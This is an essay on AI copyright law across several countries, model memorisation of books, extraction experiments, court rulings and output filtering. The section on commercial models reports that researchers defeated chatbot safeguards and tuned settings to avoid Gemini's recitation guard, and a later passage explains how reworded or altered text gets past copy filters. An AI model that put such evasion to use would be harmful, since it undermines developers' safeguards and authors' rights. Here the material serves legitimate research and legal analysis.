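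The first of two main limits follows from the purpose test. According to 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, a developer can have two purposes at once. If it fine-tunes a model on one illustrator's pictures so that the model will reproduce her protected expression, it is partly copying them for people to enjoy, and the exception doesn't apply. A developer that only wants the model to learn her general style is in a better position.

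The second limit is that the use must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. The agency's standard example is a developer that copies, without paying, a database its owner sells for data analysis, because the developer is taking what the owner sells. The guidance applies similar reasoning to some websites that block crawlers, if there are signs the owner intends to sell the contents as a dataset.

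Under the agency's reading, a Japanese novelist can't stop AI companies from training on her book simply by announcing that she doesn't want them to use it, because that isn't enough to make the training unreasonable. Walker's "middle way" of a right to train plus an opt-out would therefore give her more control than she has now. Article 30-4 also doesn't expressly require lawful access, though the agency has warned developers against knowingly collecting material from pirate sites.

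Japanese law gives less support to Google's claim that grounding is transformative. A system that fetches an article to show the user part of its text has enjoyment of the work as one of its purposes. The developer then has to rely on another provision, Article 47-5, which allows only minor uses of a work alongside the results of a search or analysis.

### Singapore

Singapore's exception, in section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, is probably the clearest of the three on whether training is covered. It applies to "computational data analysis", which the Act defines to include using a work as an example to improve how a computer program handles that kind of material. The Act gives the example of using images to train a program to recognise images.

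A developer has to meet several conditions:

1. It makes the copy for analysis, or to prepare a work for analysis, and doesn't use it for anything else.
2. It has lawful access to the material. Getting round a paywall doesn't count.
3. It doesn't knowingly copy from an infringing copy, except for certain purposes that regulations may allow. If the source is a flagrantly infringing website, the developer must also show that it couldn't reasonably have known this.
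4. It doesn't give its copies to others, except to check the results or for collaborative research.

Anthropic would have had trouble meeting the first three conditions with its pirated library. The restriction on sharing could also be a problem for anyone who assembles a training dataset and gives it away, as Common Crawl does. They might still argue fair use, which Singapore also recognises.

Copyright owners cannot opt out, and the Act voids any contract term that tries to prevent permitted analysis. A publisher can still put its articles behind a paywall, but if it posts them on an open page with a notice forbidding AI training, it can't expect a court to enforce the notice.

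Singapore is a strong example for Google of free commercial training, but it does not support the idea that copyright should ignore inputs. Section 244 of its Copyright Act sets conditions on where a developer's copies come from and what happens to them, and does not address whether the finished model's outputs resemble them.

### India

Walker didn't name the Indian decision, but he almost certainly meant the Delhi High Court's ruling in the news agency ANI's 2024 suit against OpenAI. Thyagarajan reported that the court in that case worried that having to get licences from many sources would make language models unviable.

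This supports Walker on the practical result, but it is a stretch to say that India has followed the approach of Singapore, Japan and the EU. Their statutes set out what a developer may copy and when, while India's Copyright Act has no equivalent provision for data mining. The Act permits fair dealing for listed purposes, including private research, criticism and news reporting, and training a commercial chatbot doesn't fit easily into any of them. A court can interpret those purposes generously, but it can't easily add a detailed opt-out system that Parliament never enacted.

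If the court was deciding only whether to restrain ChatGPT before trial, it would have weighed the immediate consequences for both sides without finally settling the law. Parliament could still adopt the compulsory licence that a government committee has proposed.

Walker spoke of "the courts", though the Delhi ruling comes from one High Court, and India's Supreme Court could take a different view.

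### The United Kingdom and Australia

British law permits text and data mining only for non-commercial research by someone with lawful access to the work. Complete Music Update notes that the government has proposed a wider exception twice in the past five years. The first proposal, in 2022, would have allowed mining for any purpose and given copyright owners no opt-out. Ministers dropped it after protests from the creative industries. The second, put out for consultation in December 2024, would have allowed commercial training unless owners reserved their rights, much as the EU does. Ministers abandoned it in March 2026 without choosing a replacement.

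Google is still pressing for a change. Katie O'Donovan, its head of public policy in the UK, told the Daily Telegraph that companies building AI in Britain "have to go to a different jurisdiction" as soon as they want to train a model. She said this "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of the country's AI economy, because investment goes elsewhere.

Her strongest point, which Sag also made about strict American rules, is that developers can train elsewhere and bring the finished model back. Britain would then lose the investment, and its authors would still face the competition. Complete Music Update replies that the problem disappears if American courts and other governments also require permission, but admits that this is "a very big 'if' indeed".

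A better reply is that O'Donovan attributes too much to copyright. Companies also consider electricity prices, chip supply and the location of their existing data centres when choosing where to train. The EU and Japan have had commercial mining exceptions for years, yet most of the leading developers are still American or Chinese. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. An exception might bring some training to Britain, but it is hard to say how much.

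Walker made a similar economic case in Singapore. He cited an Oxford Economics estimate that AI could add up to $6 trillion to global GDP over ten years. He also cited a study Google had commissioned from the same firm on how copyright rules affect each country's share. The $6 trillion estimate covers AI as a whole, so it can't show how much depends on free training.

Australia has gone further than Britain in rejecting Google's approach. In October 2025 its government ruled out a mining exception and asked an expert group to consider options including paid collective licences. Australian law has no general fair use defence, only exceptions for particular purposes such as research, news reporting and parody, so a company generally needs permission to train a commercial model there on copyrighted work. Complete Music Update wrote in June 2026 that rights holders in Britain and Australia seemed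 to have gained the upper hand but feared that technology companies were preparing another push.

The table gives the position for a company training a commercial model within each territory.

| Territory | Training without permission? | Main conditions | Does an opt-out bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, in Szpunar's view; the court hasn't ruled | Lawful access; copies kept only as long as needed | Yes |
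| Japan | Yes | No purpose of enjoying the work; no unreasonable harm to the owner | Generally no |
| Singapore | Yes | Lawful access; no knowing use of pirated copies; little sharing | No |
| India | Unsettled | No mining exception; one High Court has favoured developers | No statutory opt-out |
| United Kingdom | No exception | Mining exception covers only non-commercial research | Owners don't need one |
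| Australia | No exception | Exceptions cover only listed purposes | Owners don't need one |

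## Whether a trained model contains copies of works

Google's proposal separates the works used to train a model from the outputs the model produces. That separation is clear only if the trained model itself contains no copies of those works.

Google has told the UK government that trained models contain no copies of the works they were trained on. Authors who sue developers often claim that a model stores and recombines their books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested particular books on particular models and found that neither claim is true in general.

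### How a model memorizes a passage

A trained model writes by predicting the next token, as it did in training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), by the Stanford law professor Lemley and the Yale computer scientist Cooper, explains how those predictions become text. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can always pick the most likely token, or it can draw one at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. The random draw is why a chatbot may give different answers to the same question.

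Usually many continuations are plausible, and the model spreads its probability among them. English grammar allows almost any continuation of "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley", but Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, puts nearly all the probability on the words that come next in the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model has memorized the line, since nothing about English would make those words so likely.

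Repetition is the best-known cause of memorization. A sentence that appears once in the training data leads to one small adjustment among trillions to the model's weights, while a famous opening line may appear on thousands of web pages and lead to the same adjustment each time. But repetition doesn't explain everything. Researchers can't yet predict which texts a model will memorize, and they generally can't identify the weights that hold a particular text.

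In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) write that a model isn't "a magical portal that pulls fresh information from some parallel universe". They infer memorization from what the model can produce, using the same reasoning as the Copyright Office.

### The arithmetic of extraction

The standard test takes 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50 and measures the chance that it will produce the next 50 exactly. That chance, p, is the product of the 50 token probabilities:

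p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If someone tries n times with the same prompt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Small differences in the token probabilities greatly change p. Suppose their geometric mean (the single value that would give the same product if all 50 tokens had it) is 0.97. Then p is about 0.22, and ten tries will produce the passage at least once about 91% of the time. If the mean is 0.80, p falls to about 0.000014, or one success in roughly 70,000 tries, even though the correct token can still be the most likely one at every step.

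With an open model, researchers can read the probabilities directly, so they don't need to make the tries. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. That threshold is far too high to reach by luck. They also tested a novel published after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Leaving aside its copyright notice and some well-known quotations, the likeliest passage had a chance of about 1 in 10 quadrillion.

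### Two hundred books, fourteen open models

Cooper and colleagues took 200 books from the pirated Books3 collection. They selected half at random and the other half deliberately, which included popular titles and books by authors suing Meta. They then moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* alone.

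The table shows how much of two novels lay in passages that a model would reproduce with at least 1% probability. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books were like *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, in that little of their text was memorized, so averages are low. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, even though it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

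How much a model memorizes also depends on its developer's choices. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6%. Meta's newer models generally memorized more than its older ones of the same size, although Meta had trained all of them on Books3.

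The result also depends on how thoroughly the researchers test the model. They could recover about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they used 50 tokens of the book as a prompt, and nearly 80% when they used 800. A low score may therefore mean only that the test was weak.

Researchers who recover a book in pieces have to supply real text from it before each piece, so they don't get a readable copy from the model alone. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to generate a whole novel from a single prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", and they added a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book with a 99.2% match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. In a similar attempt on *Sandman Slim* that Lemley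 and Cooper describe, the model wrote a different story about Kadrey's hero.

These results complicate the evidence in Kadrey's lawsuit, where testers could get no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama. That limit is consistent with the results for *Sandman Slim*. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. This may be compatible with the 50-word limit, because Cooper and colleagues measured the book in pieces of about 38 words each. Still, a court that heard only about the 50 words would get a poor idea of how much of Coates's book was in the model.

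### Gemini and other commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers keep the weights private and add safeguards, including filters on outputs. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave the models a short opening passage from each of 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only text that closely matched the book, in order, for at least 100 words at a stretch.

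This is what they recovered from the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book | Longest close match | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers had to defeat safeguards before Claude and GPT-4.1 continued the text. Gemini and Grok continued it without this step, though Google's service had a guard against reciting copyrighted material. The guard sometimes cut the text off in early trials, so the researchers adjusted their settings to avoid it.

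Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against concluding from the table that one model memorizes more than another. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Harry Potter was an extreme case here too, and most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Grok produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that came to about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 produced none of that book by this measure, though it wrote new scenes with the same characters and much the same plot.

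Lemley and Cooper report that work from 2026 has raised the estimates. Many attempts that earlier studies counted as failures were nearly word for word, with perhaps a comma changed. Researchers also found that if they used software that searches for the likeliest continuation, instead of drawing tokens at random, they could often recover on the first try a passage that had a 0.1% chance of being drawn. This is possible because a passage can have a tiny probability and still be much likelier than any alternative.

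None of these experiments measured how often a chatbot recites a book to someone who hasn't asked for it. Lemley and Cooper say that researchers have rarely studied this and understand it poorly. People who want a free copy of Harry Potter have easier ways to get one than extracting it from a model. The experiments matter for copyright mainly as evidence about what is in the weights.

### When the law would call it a copy

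US courts haven't decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorized. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything in its training data. The Copyright Office thinks memorized passages in the weights can be copies, but Lemley and Cooper point out that it cited no case for this.

The statute doesn't settle whether a trained model contains copies. It defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", and a work is fixed when someone records it "by or under the authority of the author". Under a literal reading, an unauthorised copy wouldn't be a copy, so nobody could infringe by making one. Courts have sensibly ignored this reading, but Lemley and Cooper conclude that a judge can't decide from the wording alone how to treat a list of probabilities.

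They look instead at how much a person has to enter to produce the work. Microsoft Word can produce any novel in English, but only if someone types it, so nobody would say that Word contains Harry Potter. A compressed photograph has lost some detail but still contains the picture, because a person only has to open the file to see it. A memorized book can be closer to the Word example or to the photograph, depending on the book and the model.

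Lemley and Cooper therefore expect US courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They think Llama 3.1 70B probably does contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, since prompting it with a few words reliably produces the rest. They think it contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, because thousands of attempts to extract it produce nothing substantial.

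The hard cases are books that a model reproduces only after hundreds or thousands of tries, with a different result each time. Lemley and Cooper lean towards finding no copy in these cases, because the model holds something closer to a set of ingredients, and "a collection of ingredients is not an end product". They reason that if the one successful output in 1,000 tries was already stored in the model, so were the 999 failures, and a model can produce more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

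This is a reasonable prediction, but it would be an awkward rule to apply. The same weights might count as a copy when a researcher uses good search software but not when an ordinary user draws tokens at random. They might also become a copy years after release because somebody published a better extraction method. A cautious developer couldn't easily check in advance. Cooper and colleagues used 394 days of processor time to test about 0.1% of the books in Books3. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will change as the research improves, and call their conclusion unsatisfying.

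*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping the technical finding out of the legal test. As Lemley and Cooper summarise it, the paper compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system turns faint signals into an image, so the result may owe as much to that system as to the brain. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no second system, since the model under test writes the text itself. Their argument is stronger, because a prompt of a few words can't be the source of 300 pages.

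A copy in the weights wouldn't necessarily be unlawful. A judge might excuse it as fair use for much the same reasons judges have excused training, especially if the copy never reaches a user. A judge might also consider a copy too trivial to count if nobody can practically retrieve it, although Lemley and Cooper admit that this would extend existing law.

### Song lyrics in Munich

A German court has gone further than any American one. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics to nine songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) says GEMA complained that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple questions.

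On 11 November 2025 the court ruled for GEMA on almost everything. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it found that two OpenAI models, versions 4 and 4o, "reproducibly contained" the lyrics, and it held that memorizing them was itself a reproduction under copyright law. OpenAI couldn't rely on Germany's version of the EU mining exception. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court thought the exception covered neither the memorized lyrics nor the answers that repeated them. Distinguishing memorization from mining makes sense, because a developer can analyse a song for patterns without keeping the words.

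The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in their outputs. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI also had to compensate GEMA and disclose the revenue it had earned from the lyrics.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss firm MME (2026), and the case is pending before Munich's higher regional court. The first court chose not to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. It noted that the Hungarian case against Google might clarify the law. That now looks less likely, because Advocate General Szpunar has advised the Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training in that case.

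### Photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim, which concerned training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies that someone else may have made. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy.

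Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, and her reasoning supports Google's position. She wrote that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" it learned in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

But Getty hadn't tried to prove that the weights contained its photographs. According to Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy if making them in Britain would have infringed copyright, whether or not they contained any photographs. The judge replied that the weights had to be a copy to be an infringing copy.

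The two courts therefore disagreed less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics almost intact, while in London Getty did not dispute that the model contained no copies of its pictures. Lemley and Cooper's test could produce both results. Smith's reasoning in the London case might even help a British novelist who could show that a model had memorized her book, because the model would then contain a copy of her work.

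Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge thought the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

Even a win for Getty might leave a large gap. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability brings the weights into Britain only when someone downloads the model. People who use the web version send their requests to servers abroad, so a ruling for Getty would presumably not cover that version. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping its weights abroad and letting British customers use them over the internet.

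### What copies in the weights would do to Google's proposal

Google's statement that models contain no copies is hard to defend after the experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google can still argue that memorized text isn't a copy in the legal sense, or that fair use protects it. Both are respectable arguments about how the law should treat text in the weights, but neither is evidence that the text isn't there.

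A trained model may not contain copies of most books. If a model has learned only general patterns from *Sandman Slim*, Kadrey's complaint is about the copying that came before training, and Google's division between inputs and outputs works as intended. The division fails for a heavily memorized book, because a copy can stay in the weights and Google's test applies only to outputs.

Google wants services to take down infringing material when an owner reports it, but nobody can remove one novel from a model the way YouTube removes a video. Lemley and Cooper say that removing specific information from a model is very difficult and perhaps impossible, and that trying to do so can damage the model's other abilities. The Munich court recognised this difficulty but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA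 v OpenAI)* suggests that developers may need to combine filters with licences, or retrain future versions.

Filters stop users from seeing the text but leave it in the weights, so they wouldn't fully satisfy an order that covers the model itself. A licence would satisfy it, if the owner agreed to one. Retraining means paying for most of the work again, and leaving the book out may not be enough. Cooper and colleagues found that models from several companies had memorized the same two stretches of Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations widely copied online. A developer that deleted the novel from its training data could still produce a model that had memorized those passages.

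US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times has asked for the destruction of every GPT model that contains its articles. Lemley and Cooper think courts have good reasons to refuse such requests. They are probably right, because destroying a model over a few memorized works would also destroy what it lawfully learned from the rest. But the possibility of such an order gives a copyright owner a great deal of power in settlement talks, since a developer might pay far more than a book is worth to avoid even a small risk of losing the model.

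Developers that release their weights are more exposed to copyright claims than those that keep them private, because each download would make another copy of whatever the model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues suppose that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, which they consider a conservative figure. That would mean a million copies of the first Harry Potter book. Google has a stake in this too, since it publishes the open Gemma models, and the researchers found that one of them had heavily memorized some popular books.

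Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly. But there is at least one reason to treat them differently, which is that a company running its own chatbot can filter what users see, while anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without the filter. If the law regulated only outputs, a developer could release a model that can reproduce a novel and then blame whoever prompted it to do so.

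Lemley and Cooper's policy views are close to Google's. They would prefer a rule about whether a model generates infringing output, and ideally they would amend the statute so that copies that never reach anyone don't count. But they think current law probably does treat some models as copies of some works, which Google hasn't conceded. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, although he had no clients when the article appeared.

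Congress could give Google most of what it wants by protecting models that hold memorized text, provided the developer had taken reasonable steps to limit memorization. Cooper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may be less willing to protect a developer whose training choices made memorization much more likely, such as deliberately repeating particular books. One of the better-known precautions is removing duplicates from the training data, so even a law aimed only at outputs would have to address training data to some extent.

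If courts treat memorized text as a copy, the copyright owners of very famous books will probably benefit most, because models memorize those books most. Other authors would have trouble bringing a class action, which requires claims with a lot in common, because memorization varies from book to book. Andrea Bartz, for example, couldn't rely on the results for Harry Potter and would need a separate test of *The Lost Night*, which she might have to repeat for each new version of the model.

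## Whether infringement can be caught in the output

If copyright law did not restrict training, authors would have to rely on catching outputs that copy their work. Google proposes filters and takedown notices for this. Copyright owners can also sue, but in March 2026 the US Supreme Court made it much harder to hold a company responsible for infringement by its users.

### How filters find a copy

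Exact copies are the easiest kind of copy to catch. In his August speech, Walker said that Google has different filters for different kinds of output, which help stop its models from "exactly replicating" training material.

A developer can filter text by dividing protected books into overlapping runs of, say, 50 words and storing a short code for each run. Software then checks whether anything the model writes matches a stored code. Changing every fiftieth word of *The Lost Night* would defeat this filter, because every run would contain a changed word, though 98% of the novel would be unchanged. A looser filter that compared runs of eight words would still match 84% of them, too many for coincidence. But a model that reworded the novel scene by scene would get past both filters, and its version could still infringe.

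To find copied pictures, software can reduce each image to a coarse pattern of light and dark and compare the patterns. This works well when someone has resized or compressed a photograph. It doesn't work for a new picture of Elsa, the queen in Disney's *Frozen*, riding a motorcycle, because no existing picture has that pattern. A developer can block prompts that contain her name, but users can describe her instead. The developer can also train software to recognise her, but would have to do the same for every other protected character.

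Music raises a similar problem. Software can identify a recording by its frequencies, but a new performance of the same song may have different frequencies. Software can also compare melodies, but somebody has to decide how similar two melodies can be without infringement.

Google doesn't want software to decide whether an output infringes copyright. In its European submission, Google pointed out that the law permits some copying for criticism, news reporting and private study. A filter that finds three sentences of Bartz's novel in a chatbot's reply can't easily detect whether the user is writing a review.

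Even an accurate filter could block a lot of lawful work. Suppose that 100 of every million outputs infringe, and that a filter classifies 99% of outputs correctly. It would stop 99 infringing outputs and about 10,000 lawful ones. This is a good reason to avoid using software to make fine distinctions about everything a model produces, but a weaker one when a user has asked for Elsa by name, since a much larger share of those outputs will infringe. Mistakes also do less harm in a chatbot than on YouTube, because a user who gets a refusal can reword the prompt, while a film-maker whose video is removed may lose an audience.

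### How often AI systems copy

There are few reliable figures on how much chatbots copy in ordinary use. The extraction experiments on Gemini and other chatbots measured what determined researchers could recover, and lawsuits mostly show what copyright owners' lawyers could recover.

In a recent German case, GEMA, the collecting society that won against OpenAI over song lyrics, also sued Suno, whose music generator turns short prompts into songs. According to Conventus Law, GEMA entered 338 prompts for six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Each prompt contained the lyrics, a style and the title, but nothing about the melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and got songs with recognisably the same music as the originals.

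The Munich court ruled largely for GEMA on 31 July 2026. Its judges compared the music note by note and found that the melodies could only have come from Suno's model, because the same words could go with a different tune. Suno said GEMA had provoked the copies. The court replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, since the odds are the same each time.

At a rate of one copy in 176 attempts, 10,000 similar requests would produce about 57 copies. The rate doesn't measure how often Suno copies when people ask for an original song, because GEMA's testers supplied the lyrics and title of an existing one.

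US courts have let copyright owners withhold some of the prompts they used to test AI models for infringement. When Disney and other film studios sued the image generator Midjourney, it asked for every prompt they had tried while preparing their complaint. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that the court refused to order disclosure of prompts that hadn't produced material for the complaint. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, a magistrate judge also denied the company access to some of the publishers' test prompts, according to the law firm McKool Smith. The public can therefore see the copies that testers obtained without knowing how many attempts they needed.

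In an August 2026 brief supporting the developer in another authors' case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that large models are unlikely to produce infringing works because each training example matters less as the amount of training data grows (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*, 2026). That is probably true of an obscure photograph, but it is much less reassuring about Elsa, who may appear in the training data many thousands of times.

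### A private chapter and a public video

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for the first chapter of *The Lost Night*, and the model has memorized it and no filter blocks it. The reader sees the chapter, and the developer may keep a record of the conversation, but Bartz doesn't know it happened. A US takedown notice has to identify the infringing material and give the service enough information to find it, which she can't do for a conversation she has never seen.

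If the reader told Bartz, she could send a notice, and the developer could delete the chapter from that reader's chat history. But the reader might have saved it, and the model would be unchanged, so the next person who asked could get the chapter too. To prevent this, the developer would have to add the novel to its filter. Bartz could help by naming her book and supplying a prompt that reproduces it. That would be sensible, but Google's June paper proposes only "standard reporting and takedown mechanisms" that remove infringing content.

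Takedown works much better for a film clip on YouTube, because the clip has a public address. The film's owner can also give YouTube a reference copy for Content ID, a system that compares uploads with copyright owners' material. If there is a match, the owner can block the upload or take its advertising revenue. Google told the European Commission that owners can use Content ID whether or not AI made the upload. But the system is best at finding reused material, and a newly generated scene with Elsa may contain no footage from *Frozen*.

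The safe harbour that protects American hosts may not protect chatbots either. It covers material that a company stores "at the direction of a user", such as an uploaded video. A saved chat might qualify, but the company's own model generated the replies in it. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reported that Midjourney has nevertheless told the court that the two studios should have used the safe harbour's takedown procedure. The Munich court refused to apply the EU's equivalent protection to Suno because it regarded the generated songs as Suno's own content.

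### The tool and its user

Walker says the user should usually be liable. He said that the law draws "a clear line between the tool and how someone chooses to use it", and that it doesn't matter whether someone infringes with a pencil, a typewriter or AI. Like Google's photocopier comparison, this doesn't explain why the user should be responsible when the model itself supplies the copied text.

A company can be directly liable for copyright infringement if it makes or distributes the infringing copy, or secondarily liable if it is responsible for another person's infringement, for example by encouraging it.

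US courts generally require some deliberate act before they hold a company directly liable for what an automated system does. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, a 2008 case about a cable company's remote recording service, the Second Circuit held that the customer who ordered a recording was the one who made it. Perplexity, an AI search company that the New York Times and Chicago Tribune are suing, relies on that decision. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* notes that courts hadn't previously considered this argument in a case about a generative search engine.

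Perplexity also blames the newspapers' own testing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026), the company called the prompts in the complaints "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour. That is a fair objection to using them as evidence of what ordinary readers do, but a poor explanation of where the articles' text came from, unless the prompts already contained it.

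The copyright scholar Pager argues that developers should be directly liable when a system produces a close copy of a work it was trained on. In Pager's view, they acted deliberately when they assembled a library of copyrighted work and made it available for users to copy. This argument seems more convincing than the comparison with a recording service, because a viewer who records a film knows which film it is, while a chatbot's user may receive a memorized passage without knowing that it has an author.

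The Munich court drew a similar line. It held Suno directly liable because the company's model had memorized the songs and produced them in response to open-ended prompts. A company whose model copied a song only when users steered it towards the melody would have a better defence. This test is fairer than blaming the user every time, although lawyers will argue about when a prompt counts as steering. It is also stricter than the approach of Advocate General Szpunar, who would consider a provider's safeguards when deciding whether the provider is liable for a chatbot's answers.

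### Cox v. Sony

If a US court decides that the user made the copy, the copyright owner has to show that the developer is secondarily liable. The most common form of secondary liability is contributory liability. Under the older test, quoted in *Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a company could be liable if it knows about the infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it. In April 2025, a contributory claim by the news organisations suing OpenAI survived a motion to dismiss, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025).

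The Supreme Court narrowed the test in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026. Record labels had sued Cox, an internet provider, over subscribers who shared pirated music. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and terminated only a handful of subscribers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026). A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox and held that a company must intend its service to be used for infringement, which an owner can prove in only two ways:

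- The company actively encouraged the infringement.
- It provided a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

A general chatbot easily passes the second test, since people use it to write emails and debug software. Its developer can usually pass the first by not advertising the chatbot's ability to copy. McKool Smith reports that after *Cox*, the New York Times dropped its contributory claims against OpenAI but kept those against Microsoft. The music publishers suing Anthropic dropped all their secondary claims.

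All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor objected to the majority's reasoning in a separate opinion joined by Justice Jackson. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* explains that she worried the reasoning would weaken the incentives behind notice and takedown. A company that can ignore notices without becoming liable has less need of the safe harbour. This is a serious problem for Google's proposal, which relies on takedown for the cases that filters can't judge.

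*Cox* may not excuse every company that ignores a notice. Less than a week after that decision, a federal court in California let a photographer continue his claims against Twitter, which he said had ignored more than 100 takedown notices for his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit cautions that the ruling came at an early stage, when a judge must assume the allegations are true. Twitter was also hosting the pictures, whereas the developer in Bartz's case would have nothing to take down except one reader's chat.

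Another form of secondary liability, vicarious liability, applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. The Supreme Court's decision didn't concern it. A developer can control its model better than an internet provider can control its subscribers. But an appeals court had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed, and many chatbot users also pay a flat fee.

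If Perplexity's argument about direct liability succeeds and *Cox* blocks the contributory claim, Bartz may have only the reader left to sue. She would have to identify the reader, and a lawsuit over one chapter would cost her far more than the price of a book. Google could fairly say that one private copy does her little harm, and that a reader who posts the chapter online is easier to find. But a thousand readers with private copies could do as much damage as one who posts the chapter.

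### Promises to pay customers' legal costs

In 2023 Google and Microsoft both promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over what the companies' AI produced, and to pay any resulting damages. Google excluded customers who deliberately tried to infringe, and Microsoft covered only customers who used its safety filters.

These promises are reasonable, since a customer can't check an advertisement or a report against everything the model was trained on. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the user is responsible, because Google evidently accepts that a business can ask an innocent question and get an infringing answer. But the promises are made to the customer, so they give Bartz no claim of her own against Google.

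MiniMax, a Chinese company that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing over its video generator, says Disney must cover MiniMax's losses because it accepted the terms of use while testing the service. If that argument succeeded, a copyright owner that tested a service to check whether the developer had copied its work could become responsible for the developer's legal costs.

### The studios' cases over generated characters

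Film studios have an advantage over most authors because copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the film it appears in. Unlike a generic wizard, Darth Vader is distinctive enough, so a new picture of him can infringe even if it copies no frame of *Star Wars*.

MiniMax's advertising made the studios' case easier. The company marketed its generator, Hailuo, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' characters to promote it. The law firm Offit Kurman says MiniMax also sponsored tutorials with prompts such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". In May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the direct or secondary claims. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the advertising was enough to support a claim that MiniMax had encouraged infringement, which is one of the two routes *Cox* left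 open.

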